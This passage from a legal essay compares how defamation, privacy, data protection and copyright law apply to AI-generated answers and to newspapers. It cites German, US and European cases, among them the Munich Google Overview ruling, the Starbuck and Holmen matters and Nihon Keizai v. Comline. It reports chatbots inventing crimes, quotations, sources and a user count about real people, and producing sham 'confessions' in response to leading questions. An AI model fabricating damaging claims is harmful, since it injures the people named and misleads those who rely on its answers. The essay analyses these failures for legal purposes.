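The court gave three reasons for this. First, the Overview answered the query in its own sentences, under headings that none of the sources used, and Google alone controls the system that arranged them. Second, the linked pages did not contain the damaging claims, and the judges gave this the most weight. The Overview had tied the publishers to other firms, but an affidavit from the German publishers' and booksellers' association showed that no such connection existed, which Google did not seriously contest. Third, the publishers would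 have had no adequate remedy if Google only had to remove obvious violations, because they could not sue the linked sites for claims those sites had never made.

If the city newspaper had made the false accusation and the Overview had only rephrased it, only the first of these grounds would help the director, because the claim would exist in a source and she could sue the paper. The ruling therefore supports liability much more strongly for claims the AI invents than for claims it repeats from a source.

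Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The judges instead treated the AI answer like a newspaper headline, applying German press law's concept of the front-page reader, who glances at a self-contained statement and takes it as it stands. The Overview carried a label identifying it as AI output but no warning that it might be wrong. The court added that if users had to check every answer against its links, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. This is the most direct court ruling so far on the disclaimer defence.

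On 28 May 2026 the court prohibited Google from repeating the claims. PPC Land reports that each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or the detention of Google's executives for up to six months, and that Google must bear 80% of the costs. The order also applies outside Germany. The publishers lost on two statements. The judges thought one of these, about working with a debt collection agency, was too mild to make Google prove it true. The injunction is interim, and Google had the right to appeal.

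Other German courts have taken a similar view. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for false Overviews, but dismissed a claim about one on a medical procedure because the text, read as a whole, was not false. A Hamburg court ruled the same month on a chatbot's fabrication, and a court in Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026 under unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that court may be the first to settle the matter nationally.

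Volokh, in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, expected that American law would treat the Munich facts in much the same way, except that a temporary injunction would be harder to get. The exception matters because an injunction only requires the defendant to stop, so the Munich judges did not have to decide whether anyone at Google had been careless. Carelessness is usually the hardest thing to prove in an American suit for damages.

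### Who it was about and who read it

An AI system, like a newspaper, can attribute one man's crime to another. In July 2023 Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million because its Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. According to Haynes Boone, a law firm that represents media companies, the answer included the false claim that the technologist had received an eighteen-year sentence for seditious conspiracy. The answer was plainly about him, because anyone who looked him up and read about the conviction would have thought it was his. The court sent the dispute to arbitration, so it never ruled on whether the answer was about him.

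Publication requires only one reader besides the person defamed, but it is much easier to prove against a newspaper than against a chatbot's maker. Courts presume that people read a circulating newspaper, but have no reason to presume that anyone else received an answer a chatbot wrote for one user. If the director types her own name into a chatbot and reads that she hid the test results, the company has not published the claim, because only she has seen it. To prove publication, she has to find someone else who got the same answer.

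Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, faced this difficulty in Delaware. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI systems produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements, but did not argue that any of them was true. He pointed to his children and colleagues, to two strangers who had asked him about such accusations, and to output from Google's own AI that put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917.

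Google objected that Starbuck could not say the system routinely makes things up and then rely on its output. Adams accepted the figure for now, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible, and she could not rule out that the system tracks its users and had counted correctly. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, so the number was probably made up, like the shooting. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that the two strangers would eventually have to give their names and testify. Google's own logs may be better evidence if it has kept them, because it may be able to search them for the false sentence. A newspaper has no such record of who read which paragraph.

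### Fault when nobody had seen the sentence

In American defamation law, the degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Public figures have to prove actual malice. Private people and companies usually need to prove only negligence, though on matters of public concern they must generally also prove actual harm. Cason decided that Walters was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights, because he had put himself forward as a commentator and had a large audience through which he could reply. She also held that he would have lost even if he had needed to prove only negligence.

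Negligence in Georgia means failing to do what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience would have done. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led its industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no expert to rebut this. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was itself negligent because OpenAI knew that it would sometimes invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a company could not run a language model, however careful it was, without paying for every mistake.

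Her comparison with publishers is partly fair. Newspapers also know that they make mistakes, and nobody considers it negligent to publish one for that reason. But a court judging a newspaper looks at one story, and asks whether the reporter read the test results and called the director for comment. No one did anything comparable for an AI answer, so a court can only examine how the company built and tested the system, and the claimant needs evidence from engineers. The ruling also gives the largest companies some advantage. According to Goldman's blog, a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard it has to meet, while a smaller rival might fall short of it. Arguing about the standard would be expensive for both sides.

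A better-prepared claimant could point to a specific safeguard that the company left out. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes that chatbots often find errors in their own answers when a user asks for more detail. If so, a company could program its system to check each answer before showing it, and leaving out that check looks more like carelessness than the errors alone do. Volokh's test for private individuals is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the errors, so this evidence would be relevant, and Cason's ruling does not exclude it.

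Actual malice is harder to prove because it is a state of mind. When the defendant is a company, Adams explained, the claimant has to show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. At a newspaper, the claimant can question a reporter and an editor. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor, told Columbia Journalism Review that the present fault rules assume "a real human speaker with a real human state of mind". In the Georgia case, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. OpenAI's general knowledge that its system made errors was not enough to show actual malice.

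Starbuck tried to get round this by alleging that Google had deliberately engineered its AI to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. His evidence included output from the AI that appeared to admit this. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The apparent admission is unlikely to be persuasive at trial, because chatbots readily produce confessions in response to leading questions and nothing suggests that a model's output can reveal its makers' motives.

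She also accepted, for now, that the AI's invented sources could be evidence of malice, because courts have inferred malice when human writers made up sources. The inference is much weaker here, because a reporter who makes up a source knows she is doing it, while an invented citation in an AI answer doesn't show what any Google employee knew.

### Telling the company

A complaint changes this, because afterwards somebody at the company does know. Volokh thinks ignoring a complaint probably amounts to actual malice, but this leaves open what a company would have to do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* answers this question using the case of a man it calls R.R. ChatGPT had falsely said that he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and had invented a Reuters quotation as support.

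R.R. writes to the company. An employee searches a news database and finds that the quoted article doesn't exist and that there is no record of a prosecution. The company adds the false claim to a table, and a separate filter checks each new answer against the table and deletes any match before the user sees it, so the company doesn't have to retrain the model. Volokh expects such a filter to remove some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some reworded versions of the libel, but he would require only reasonable steps. He thinks a company whose model could score near the 90th percentile on the bar exam could probably do this, and that it should have to prove otherwise.

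Newspapers already have a similar duty. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) the Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice against a newspaper that had been offered tape recordings contradicting its story and never listened to them. If the director tells a reporter that she sent the results to the schools on the day she got them, the reporter has to look into it. Volokh would ask slightly less of AI companies. He thinks they should not have to investigate when an answer accurately reports a credible source, even if the person concerned disputes it. He also compares AI companies with bookshops and newsstands, which don't write what they sell but are liable if they keep selling a publication after learning that it contains a particular libel.

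Starbuck's case comes closer to testing this than any other so far. He complained publicly to Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard had wrongly linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Starbuck sent Google written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which its legal department received. All 22 statements in the lawsuit date from after those notices.

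Adams did not know what the notices contained, but she let the claim continue because they might have identified the same false statements and might have reached the people responsible for policing the AI's answers, who then did nothing. She did not adopt Volokh's rule, because she was deciding only whether Starbuck should have the chance to prove his allegations. If he proves them, a judge or jury will have to decide whether Google's failure to act amounts to malice.

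The case also shows where the rule would be hard to apply. R.R.'s problem was a single invented conviction that kept recurring, which a filter can look for. Starbuck's complaint lists many different false claims, only some of which recurred, and a filter for accusations of assault would not have caught the claim about the shooting. Google could stop its systems from answering any question about him, but people have good reasons to ask about a man who campaigns against large companies. Courts or lawmakers would have to decide whether a complaint gives notice of one false sentence or of the system's tendency to invent things about that person. The question hardly arises with newspapers, which rarely print a series of unrelated libels about the same person.

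In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the publishers used the online form it referred them to. A search on 10 February still produced much the same Overview, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Google told the court that an update to its model had removed the text. This did not satisfy the judges, because no one could reliably rule out that the text would return, a problem a newspaper does not have once it has corrected an online article. The court left open whether a duty that begins only with a complaint might be enough for AI answers in general. It rejected Google's argument that the duty covers only obvious violations, because Google could check an Overview against its sources without contacting anyone.

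Some proposals would allow a claim only after a complaint. One in a journal of the James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank in Florida, would treat an AI company as the source of a false statement only if several conditions held, including real injury and a failure to act within a reasonable time after notice. That would protect companies considerably more than Volokh's approach, under which a private person could also sue over answers given before the complaint if the company had been negligent. AI companies would also not be liable for libels published before a complaint, a protection that no newspaper has.

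Georgia allows punitive damages for defamation only if the claimant first asks for a correction or retraction. Walters never asked, which hurt his case. The rule works as well for AI answers as for newspapers, and asking takes the victim little effort.

### Proving harm

Walters also admitted in a deposition that the false answer had done him no harm, and the only person who received it had not believed it. Some American courts presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted any such presumption.

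Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota with about 200 employees, has a much stronger case. When its sales dropped, it asked former customers why they had cancelled. They said they had learned from Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but there had never been such a lawsuit. UK Human Rights Blog, drawing on a report in the *New York Times*, adds that Google suggested a settlement of the nonexistent lawsuit as soon as someone typed the company's name into the search box. Wolf River sued in March 2025. As a private company, it should have to prove only negligence, and it can name customers who left because they believed the false claim. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to have it sent back to state court.

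Most victims will be somewhere between these two. John Goldberg, a law professor who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, contrasts two private individuals. One has a strong claim because she lost a job offer after the employer asked a chatbot about her and got an invented crime. The other hears from a friend that a certain question produces an invented crime about him, but doesn't know who else has asked it. Goldberg expects him to struggle to prove any loss. He also thinks disclaimers will have their main effect here, because they may make a judge or jury doubt that anybody relied on the answer, even though they don't defeat the claim outright.

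Starbuck relied on emotional distress, describing his fear of attacks on his family and noting that the FBI was investigating death threats against him. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, does not presume harm. Adams replied that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury, so Starbuck's complaint was sufficient in either state. Starbuck had already sued Meta over its chatbot in April 2025, and the two sides settled within four months. Settlements leave courts with few chances to decide these questions.

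### What error rates can prove

Because courts have to judge an AI system as a whole, its error rate is relevant evidence. The best-known figures come from the study Sulzberger cited, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was bad sourcing, in 31%, while 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or out-of-date information. Only the inaccuracies could support a defamation claim, and only if they damaged someone.

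*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is a larger study of Google's summaries. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the Overviews into factual claims and to compare each of 98,020 claims with the pages the Overview cited. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the point; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

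The 11.0% that lacked support is a share of claims, while the broadcasters counted whole answers, so the two studies' results are closer than they look. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues could check had at least one unsupported claim.

The true error rate is probably lower. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which Overviews often cite, and they calculate that the 11.0% could fall to about 5.3% if those pages supported every claim in doubt. Some other mismatches came from weather forecasts that had changed by the time the researchers saved the page. A claim that no cited page mentions may also still be true. But an Overview can repeat an error from a page it cites, which this method would count as a success.

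Claims that go beyond or contradict their sources resemble those at issue in two lawsuits that The Volokh Conspiracy reported in June 2026. The suits allege that AI summaries overstated the allegations in published documents, including charges by the US financial regulator. Volokh remarks that newspapers often face such suits. A lawyer can prove the overstatement simply by comparing the summary with its source.

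For negligence, an error rate shows that the company could foresee mistakes, which nobody disputes. It does not show that reasonable care would have prevented them, which Walters failed to prove. A low rate does not protect a defendant either, since a newspaper with an excellent record is still liable for one careless story. Most of the errors in these studies would also not support a defamation claim. About half of the trending searches were about sports, and one error that Xu and colleagues list is the claim that the Artemis II spacecraft orbited the Moon, when it only flew past. Neither study measured how often AI answers make false and damaging statements about named people, which is the rate a court would most want to know.

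Differences between rates are more useful to a claimant. In the Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked, the cited pages supported 93.7% of claims about politics and 94.8% of claims about health, against 89.0% overall. Google also showed Overviews for only 7.5% of political searches. Google could cite these figures as evidence that it takes care where mistakes matter most, but a claimant could use them to argue that Google knows how to reduce errors and chose to do so only for some subjects.

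The researchers' method may be more useful to a claimant than their results. Using an ordinary commercial language model and written instructions, they found 2,609 claims that contradicted a page the Overview cited. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98; the other two were too lenient. If university researchers could run such a check afterwards, Google could presumably run one before showing the text, as the Munich judges also thought. Google might answer that checking every Overview would slow down search and cost too much across billions of queries. If asked to check only sentences that accuse a named person or company of wrongdoing, it could more easily reply that it already does, if that is true. PPC Land reports that in the Munich case Google did not show that it or its AI had reviewed the statements at all.

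## Privacy and the journalistic exemption

Unlike defamation law, privacy law can apply to true statements. In Europe it also governs what a company does with facts about people before it publishes them. European newspapers have fewer data protection duties than AI companies, which is a problem for the argument that both should follow the same rules. Giving AI companies journalism's privacy rules could remove duties they already have.

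An invented case shows how far the legal systems differ. In 2009 a court convicted a 23-year-old clerk at a city water utility of stealing from his employer and jailed him for six months. The city newspaper reported the case accurately and still has the article in its online archive. The man has stayed out of trouble since and now runs a café. In 2026 a landlord considering him as a tenant for a second shop types his name into a chatbot, which searches the web, finds the article and opens its answer with the theft. Some countries treat an old conviction like his as spent, so he would no longer have to disclose it for most purposes.

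### The American privacy torts

American privacy law consists largely of torts, which are civil wrongs the victim can sue over. Public disclosure of private facts means publicising something private about a person when the disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the public has no legitimate interest in it. The legitimate-interest condition is the basis of the newsworthiness defence, and courts usually give editors wide discretion to decide what is news. False light means publicising something that gives a false and highly offensive impression of a person, even if it doesn't damage their reputation. The Supreme Court held in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967) that a false light claim over a matter of public interest requires actual malice. Several states, including Texas and Florida, reject the false light tort because it overlaps so much with defamation.

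For both torts, publicity means telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is bound to become public knowledge, whereas defamation requires only one reader. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about lead in the school taps, and it names a pupil with lead in her blood, using a name it found on a parents' forum. A newspaper that printed the name could well be liable, since the water is news but one child's blood test probably isn't. The chatbot's maker could argue that the chatbot told only one person. The family would have to show that many other people got the same answer, so applying the newspaper's rule to the chatbot would do little to help them. An AI Overview shown to everyone who searched for the school would be much closer to newspaper publication.

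The café owner would lose against both the newspaper and the AI company. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot penalise the press for accurately publishing information from court records open to the public. In 1971, California's supreme court had let a man sue *Reader's Digest* for naming him in an article about a truck hijacking he had committed 11 years earlier. In *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), the California court held that *Cox* and later decisions had ruled out such claims. Steve Gates had served three years for his part in covering up a murder and had lived lawfully since, but he could not sue over a documentary that named him.

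Clearing the record would not help him much either. Connecticut law treats a person as never having been arrested once prosecutors drop the charges and enough time passes. After prosecutors dropped the charges against Lorraine Martin, she sued newspapers that kept reports of her arrest online. A federal appeals court ruled against her in 2015 because the statute did not make accurate reports of her arrest false. California's consumer privacy statute gives people a right to have some data deleted, but it excludes public records and information from widely distributed media. American AI companies therefore already have about as much freedom as newspapers to repeat a true fact from a court report.

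### Misuse of private information in Britain

English law has a tort called misuse of private information. A court asks whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy and, if so, whether that outweighs the publisher's freedom of expression. The leading case is *Campbell v MGN* (2004), in which the House of Lords found for the model Naomi Campbell by three votes to two. The *Daily Mirror* could report that she was a drug addict, because she had publicly denied it, but it could not publish the details of her treatment at Narcotics Anonymous or photographs of her outside a meeting. The tort doesn't require wide publicity, so the pupil with lead in her blood would have a better claim in England than in the United States, even if only one parent saw the answer.

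Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, if the café owner sues for libel over his spent conviction, the publisher can plead truth, but the defence fails if he proves that the publisher acted with malice, which here means an improper motive. He might be able to prove malice against an editor with a grudge, but an AI answer has no motive, and nobody at the AI company chose to mention him.

The café owner would do better under the rules for search engines. In *NT1 & NT2 v Google* (2018), two businessmen asked the High Court in London to make Google remove links to reports of their spent convictions. NT1, who had received four years for a false accounting conspiracy, lost partly because he was still in business, had shown no remorse and had misled the public. NT2, who had received six months for conspiring to intercept communications, had pleaded guilty and shown remorse. The judge, Mark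 Warby, ordered Google to remove the links about NT2 but awarded no damages. The articles themselves could stay online. The café owner's case looks much like NT2's.

Warby rejected Google's claim to the journalistic exemption in British data protection law. He thought journalism was a broad concept but did not include every way of conveying information. He also found no evidence that anyone at Google had considered the public interest in the links before NT1 complained. The exemption still depends on a reasonable belief that publication is in the public interest, so an AI company would face the same obstacle as with the public-interest defence to libel.

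### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies throughout the EU and in Norway, and Britain has kept a similar version. It covers nearly anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting a web page to writing a sentence. Several of its duties bear on AI answers:

- A company needs a legal basis for each use. For training, AI companies usually rely on their "legitimate interests", which must not be outweighed by the interests of the people in the data.
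- It must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
- People can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, have it erased.
- Data about health, religion, politics or sex life has extra protection. So do criminal convictions, which a company may process only under official control or when a law with safeguards allows it.

Without the journalistic exemption, a reporter investigating a minister for bribery would need a law authorising her even to record details of the suspected crime. Article 85 of the GDPR therefore requires each country to exempt journalism from such requirements where necessary for freedom of expression. The exemptions vary by country, but none may remove a person's right to complain to a regulator, go to court or claim compensation under the GDPR.

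AI companies without the exemption have found some of these duties hard to meet. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a complaint by a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person. It could search for a precise identifier, and found no trace of the person's email address, but acknowledged that such a search would miss other mentions. For example, a search for the café owner's email address would not find a 2009 article that gave only his name. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training. The person didn't reply, so the regulator closed the complaint.

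### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the answer was right about his home town and the number of his sons. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained on his behalf to the Norwegian regulator that OpenAI had broken the accuracy duty. Noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine (noyb, 2025).

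Holmen had little to gain from defamation law, because he was the only person known to have seen the answer. The accuracy duty applies even if nobody else sees the answer, so a journalistic exemption covering accuracy would have taken away his best claim. The exemption does less harm when a newspaper has it, because thousands of people would read an accusation it printed, and Holmen could sue for libel.

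OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the falsehood stopped when ChatGPT began searching the web for people's names. Noyb argues that this isn't enough because the model may still contain the false information. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could block data from appearing but not correct it.

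Regulators disagree about whether a model contains information about Holmen at all. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model holds only statistical relationships between fragments of words, and that the law therefore applies to its outputs but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said later that year that the answer depends on the model. A reliable filter on the output might satisfy the accuracy duty if Hamburg is right, but OpenAI might have to retrain the model if noyb is right. Either way, a warning to check important information is unlikely to be enough, because a task force of European regulators took the preliminary view in May 2024 that such warnings help users but don't satisfy the accuracy principle.

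In November 2026 noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with the Irish authority now in charge and no entry since June 2025. The group had tried to keep the case from going to Ireland. Its complaint described OpenAI's Dublin office as a sales operation with no real say over the model, and accused the Irish regulator of protecting companies by inaction. Much depends on that regulator because, under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases.

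### The fine that a Rome court annulled

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, had acted much sooner. It banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023 and lifted the ban in April on conditions. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It said the company had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had explained its practices poorly, had no system for checking users' ages and had failed to report a data breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in Italian newspapers and on radio, television and the internet.

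On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante should then have passed the case to the Irish regulator. The Garante had passed on only the breaches it regarded as continuing and kept those it considered finished. Colla found no legal basis for that distinction.

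The judge did not decide whether OpenAI needed a legal basis for training on articles and other web pages, or whether it had one, so neither side can cite the ruling on that point. The page for the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now contains only a notice that the regulator has temporarily removed the decision.

The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that the ruling could leave no regulator able to act. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, and the commentary casts doubt on whether Ireland can punish conduct from that period. If this is right, an AI company could launch throughout Europe, open an office in one country while investigations continue, and escape the other regulators. No other European authority has published a final decision on the launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

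### Could an AI company claim the exemption?

For years the EU's highest court read "journalism" broadly enough that an AI company might have hoped to qualify for the exemption. In *Satamedia* (2008), a Finnish business collected the public tax records of about 1.2 million people, printed them in a newspaper and sold them by text message. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this could count as journalism if its only purpose was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. The publisher didn't have to be a media company, and it could make a profit. The Finnish courts then decided that the business did not qualify. In *Buivids* (2019), a man filmed police officers in a Latvian station and posted the video on YouTube. The Court held that someone who isn't a professional journalist could still qualify, but added that not everything published on the internet is journalism.

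Under these cases alone, an AI company could argue that it exists to inform the public, but that argument became much weaker in July 2026. A Swedish company called Legal Newsdesk sold access to a searchable database of criminal judgments. A man convicted in 2011 asked it to erase his data, and sued when it didn't do so promptly. In *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that publishing for journalistic purposes requires more than making information available. The publisher must edit or adapt the material, or at least follow an editorial policy, and must also verify the facts and comply with the profession's ethical rules. The Court left the Swedish judge to decide whether the database met these requirements, but thought it probably didn't.

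AI answers adapt their sources, and a company could describe its instructions to the model as an editorial policy. The other conditions would be harder to meet. Few AI companies follow a journalists' code, and an answer checked, at most, against its own sources is unlikely to count as verified fact. A newspaper whose chatbot answers only from the paper's edited archive would have a much stronger claim, because its journalists verified the articles, although the chatbot might still distort them. An AI research tool available only to newsrooms might also qualify, since the Court accepted that supplying documents exclusively for journalism could come within the exemption.

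Google has already argued in Canada that its search engine is covered by the journalistic exemption, which applies to information used for journalistic purposes "and for no other purpose". A man wanted Google to stop showing old newspaper articles when people searched for his name. In 2023 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Google by two to one. The majority reasoned that Google Search ranks pages by relevance, whether or not they are journalism. The dissenting judge, Wyman Webb, compared Google to a shop that sells newspapers, and thought that delivering a journalist's article was part of journalism.

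Webb's comparison fits an AI answer less well than a list of links, because a newsagent doesn't rewrite the paper. AI companies do have one advantage over Google, because the judge at first instance had ruled against it partly for creating nothing, and a chatbot writes its own text. She also relied on Google's lack of any effort to establish whether its results were fair or accurate, so an AI company would need evidence that it checks its answers.

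Lawmakers could still extend the exemption to AI companies if they wanted identical rules. In Europe this would free the companies from much of the work of justifying their training data, answering requests like the one from 2023 and keeping a person's conviction out of an answer. But if lawmakers kept the Court's conditions, the companies would have to verify claims about people before showing them and accept a press code. Many press codes restrict naming children and criminals' relatives. Chatbots would be slower and would probably refuse more questions about private individuals, so a company could reasonably prefer its current duties.

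### An old conviction in Europe

European law treats a newspaper's article differently from a search engine's link to it. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, complained that a Google search for his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property over social security debts. Spain's regulator let the newspaper keep the notices, which it had published lawfully, but ordered Google to remove the links. In *Google Spain*, the ruling behind the "right to be forgotten", the Court of Justice of the European Union (2014) agreed that a search engine could have to remove links even when the article stays online. The journalistic exemption could cover the newspaper but apparently not Google.

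The Court was particularly concerned that results for a person's name give anyone a structured profile of that person. This concern applies at least as strongly to a chatbot, which writes the profile itself. The right has limits. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the person's interests generally outweigh those of the search company and the public, unless, for example, the person's role in public life gives people a strong reason to know. The GDPR's right to erasure also has an exception for freedom of expression, which any company can invoke, whether or not it does journalism.

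In a 2019 case about Google and the French regulator, the Court held that the limits on criminal data apply to search engines, but only once a person asks for links to be removed. Even if the links may stay, Google has to arrange the results so that, taken together, they reflect the person's current legal position. An equivalent rule for chatbots would forbid an answer that reported an arrest but left out the acquittal.

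The café owner would therefore have a good case for keeping the theft out of answers to questions about his name. The crime was minor, he was young, he holds no public office, and 17 years have passed. He would have a harder time against the newspaper, though the exemption wouldn't necessarily defeat his claim. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an order requiring the newspaper *Le Soir* to replace a driver's name with an initial in its online archive. The driver had caused a fatal crash in 1994 and later obtained legal rehabilitation. Five of the 17 judges disagreed with the ruling. In 2018 the court had rejected a similar claim by two men convicted of murdering a well-known actor, because the public still had an interest in the case.

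A successful claim would be easier to enforce against a search engine than against a chatbot. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (May 2026), OpenAI considers it infeasible to remove a person's information from a trained model. Instead, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist that keeps them out of answers, and it filters them from future training. It does this only if it can establish that the information belongs to the person asking, which is often impossible for someone with a common name. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI has since changed some of its practices.

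A blocklist, like the filters proposed for libels, can remove too much. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it reached certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor it had earlier falsely accused of sexual harassment. A block on the café owner's name would also hide reviews of his café, and it might affect other people with the same name.

Because the chatbot found the 2009 article through grounding, its maker could leave the model alone and only stop the system from using that article when someone asks about him by name, which is roughly what Google does with links. But the landlord could ask, without naming him, whether the owner of the café on Mill Street is trustworthy, and the system might find the name in a business register and then search for it. The right that the Court created in 2014 covers searches for a person's name, but no court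 has yet decided whether it applies when the software makes the search.

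## When a summary of an article infringes copyright

Newspapers have long taken stories from each other, and copyright law mostly lets them. Under the same rules, AI companies could lawfully summarise a great deal of journalism, but publishers argue that AI answers take more than a rival newspaper lawfully could.

### What one newspaper may take from another

Copyright doesn't protect facts, and the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a copied telephone directory, that the work of collecting them doesn't change this. The reporter's six-week wait for the lead results therefore gives her paper no copyright in them, and copyright law doesn't require a rival paper that rewrites her story to name hers.

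Besides the wording, the newspaper's copyright can cover the choice and order of the facts, if that choice and order show some originality. It doesn't cover the utility director's remarks, because the newspaper only quoted them.

American courts decide whether a rewrite took too much by asking if it is "substantially similar" to the original. McMahon (2025) explains in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* that the usual test is whether an ordinary reader would overlook the differences and conclude that one text was copied from the other. A news article mixes facts with expression, so the court has to leave out the facts and compare only the expression.

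The leading case on news summaries is *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business articles. The federal appeals court in New York held that most of the abstracts infringed, despite being in another language, because they followed the articles sentence by sentence and kept the facts in much the same order. Comline could have lawfully reported the same facts in a different arrangement, with different sentences and phrasing. The court found that one abstract, which used about 20% of the original article, did not infringe, but it declined to make that percentage a general rule.

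### The "hot news" exception

American law once also protected fresh news. During the First World War, Britain and France barred the International News Service (INS) from their cables. INS copied Associated Press (AP) reports from bulletin boards and early newspaper editions on the East Coast, then telegraphed the news to its own customers. Some of them could print it as early as AP's papers in the west. In *INS v. AP* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled for AP. It accepted that nobody can own the news against the public, but gave AP a "quasi property" in fresh news that it could enforce against competitors. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, partly because he thought legislators were better placed than judges to write such a rule.

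Very little of the exception remains. It rested on a kind of federal judge-made law that the Supreme Court abandoned in 1938, so it survives only in the law of a few states, chiefly New York. The Copyright Act also overrides state-law claims that do the same job as copyright. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), about a pager that showed live basketball scores, the New York appeals court left room for a hot news claim only if five things are true:

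- The plaintiff spends money to gather the information.
- The information loses value quickly.
- The defendant is free-riding on the plaintiff's work.
- The two compete directly.
- Copying of this kind would threaten the existence or quality of the plaintiff's service.

The NBA lost, and in 2011 the same court ruled against Barclays and two other banks that wanted to stop a website from reporting their stock recommendations before the market opened.

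An AI answer about the lead tests would fit the five conditions better than either of those cases. The newspaper paid for the reporting, the story is worth most on the first morning, and the AI company did none of the work. In 2011 the court said that the banks were making news and the website was reporting it, whereas here the newspaper did the reporting, as AP had. The newspaper would still need evidence that the AI answers threaten its journalism, and a judge receptive to the claim. Sidney Stein, who is hearing the New York copyright cases against OpenAI, dismissed the *New York Times*'s misappropriation claim in April 2025 because the Copyright Act overrode it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in December he dismissed an unjust enrichment claim by Ziff Davis, a digital media publisher, for the same reason.

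### The press publishers' right and the dolphins of Lake Balaton

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers a right of their own. Under Article 15, online services need a publisher's permission to reproduce its publications or make them available online. The right lasts about two years after publication and doesn't cover links or "individual words or very short extracts". The directive is older than ChatGPT, and its drafters were mostly thinking of search engines and news aggregators.

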